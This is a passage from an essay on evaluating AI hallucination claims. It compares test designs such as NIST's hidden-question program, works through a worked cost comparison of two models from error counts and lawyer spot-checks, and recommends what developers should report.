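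In July, NIST launched a program that tests models on unpublished datasets (NIST, 2026). Organizations supply the datasets, developers submit their models, and NIST will publish the scores with measures of uncertainty. The program began with three tests and results from one model, so it can't yet help buyers choose between models.

| Kind of test | What it protects against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
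| Fixed public questions, as Norman and colleagues propose | Bad questions and results that nobody can repeat | Developers can train on the questions |
| Hidden questions, as in NIST's program | Training on the test | Outsiders can't inspect the questions |
| New questions from a public source, as in HalluLens | Memorized questions | Some answer keys are wrong |
| New documents from invented facts, as in RIKER | Memorized questions and wrong answer keys | The documents are artificial |

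Bang and colleagues have published their code, so the disagreement is mainly about whether the questions should stay fixed and public. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method, the grader's instructions and last year's questions, but keep this year's questions private. Outsiders can use the old questions to judge the quality of the current ones, as long as the same people write both. The nonprofit could do the same, and share the cost of expert answers by swapping retired questions with other tenants' groups.

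### A comparison from raw counts to a decision

The nonprofit is choosing between two models, Alder and Birch. On a public quiz of short factual questions, without search, Alder gets 14% wrong and Birch 22%. The nonprofit then gives both models the same 800 randomly chosen questions from tenants and lets them search its guidance pages.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Abstentions | 40 | 128 |
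| Replies that the grader flagged | 80 | 60 |
| Flagged replies that the lawyers found faulty | 56 | 36 |
| Replies that the grader passed | 680 | 612 |
| Passed replies that the lawyers checked | 170 | 153 |
| Faulty replies among those | 8 | 3 |
| Estimated faulty replies among all that passed | 32 | 12 |
| Estimated faulty replies in total | 88 (11%) | 48 (6%) |

The lawyers checked a quarter of the replies that the grader passed, so each error they found there counts as four errors. They read 463 replies in all, which takes about 77 hours at ten minutes each.

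The grader's flags alone give error rates of 10% for Alder and 7.5% for Birch, a gap that chance could explain. Adding the lawyers' checks widens the gap to 5 points because the grader missed more of Alder's errors than of Birch's. The 95% interval for the gap is 1.1 to 8.9 points, which accounts for both the choice of prompts and the lawyers' partial check.

Per 1,000 questions, Alder makes about 110 errors and abstains 50 times. At $120 per error and $8 per abstention, that costs $13,600. Birch makes about 60 errors and abstains 160 times, which costs $8,480. Even if the true gap in error rate is only 1.1 points, Birch's 11 fewer errors save $1,320, more than the $880 its extra abstentions cost.

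The nonprofit chooses Birch. Alder has memorized more facts, which helps on a quiz without search, but it tends to add details that aren't in the guidance. Alder would be the better choice if an error were less than about 2.2 times as bad as an abstention, as it might be for a trivia app.

### What developers could publish

Few buyers can spend 77 hours of lawyers' time on every model. Developers could make their own claims much easier to check, starting by reporting error counts for the old and new models. Reporting "60 faulty replies in 1,000 before, 30 in 1,000 now" instead of "50% fewer hallucinations" would let readers calculate the error rates and confidence intervals as well as the relative improvement.

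Developers could also release some of the prompts. Privacy is an obstacle, but a developer could ask users for permission, or let a neutral body such as NIST hold the prompts and run the test. The released sample has to be random, and preferably chosen by an outsider. If a developer reports errors in 3% of replies, outsiders who rerun 500 of the prompts should find about 15, and will usually find between 8 and 22. If they found 40, either the reported rate or the grading would need explaining. The developer would have to replace the released prompts afterward, because other companies could train on them.

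The results should include the grader's error rates for each model, as Fiedler recommends, and the number of human labels behind those rates. Outsiders also need the exact model version, prompts and settings. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) says that replication is impossible without these details. It also warns about selective reporting, giving the example of a team that runs three studies and publishes only the favorable one. A developer could avoid that suspicion by naming its tests in advance and reporting every result, including any that got worse.

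Existing standards cover parts of this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out what developers should report about tests for chemical and biological dangers, including who the graders were, how many times the test ran and how uncertain the result is. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) provides a more general template for checking whether the prompts, scoring and access conditions allow a fair comparison between models. *Frontier Lag* (2026) points out that most medical checklists for AI cover clinical trials, studies of diagnostic tools and similar research, not tests of off-the-shelf models.

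A standard for hallucination claims could also borrow STREAM's requirement that developers state what results would rule a dangerous capability in or out. Before testing, a developer could commit to claiming a reduction in hallucinations only if the share of faulty replies falls by at least a fifth on a random sample of ordinary conversations and right answers are at least as frequent as before. These standards are voluntary, so for now the most practical way to get the numbers is for large customers to require them in their contracts. They could adapt wording from the Pieces settlement.
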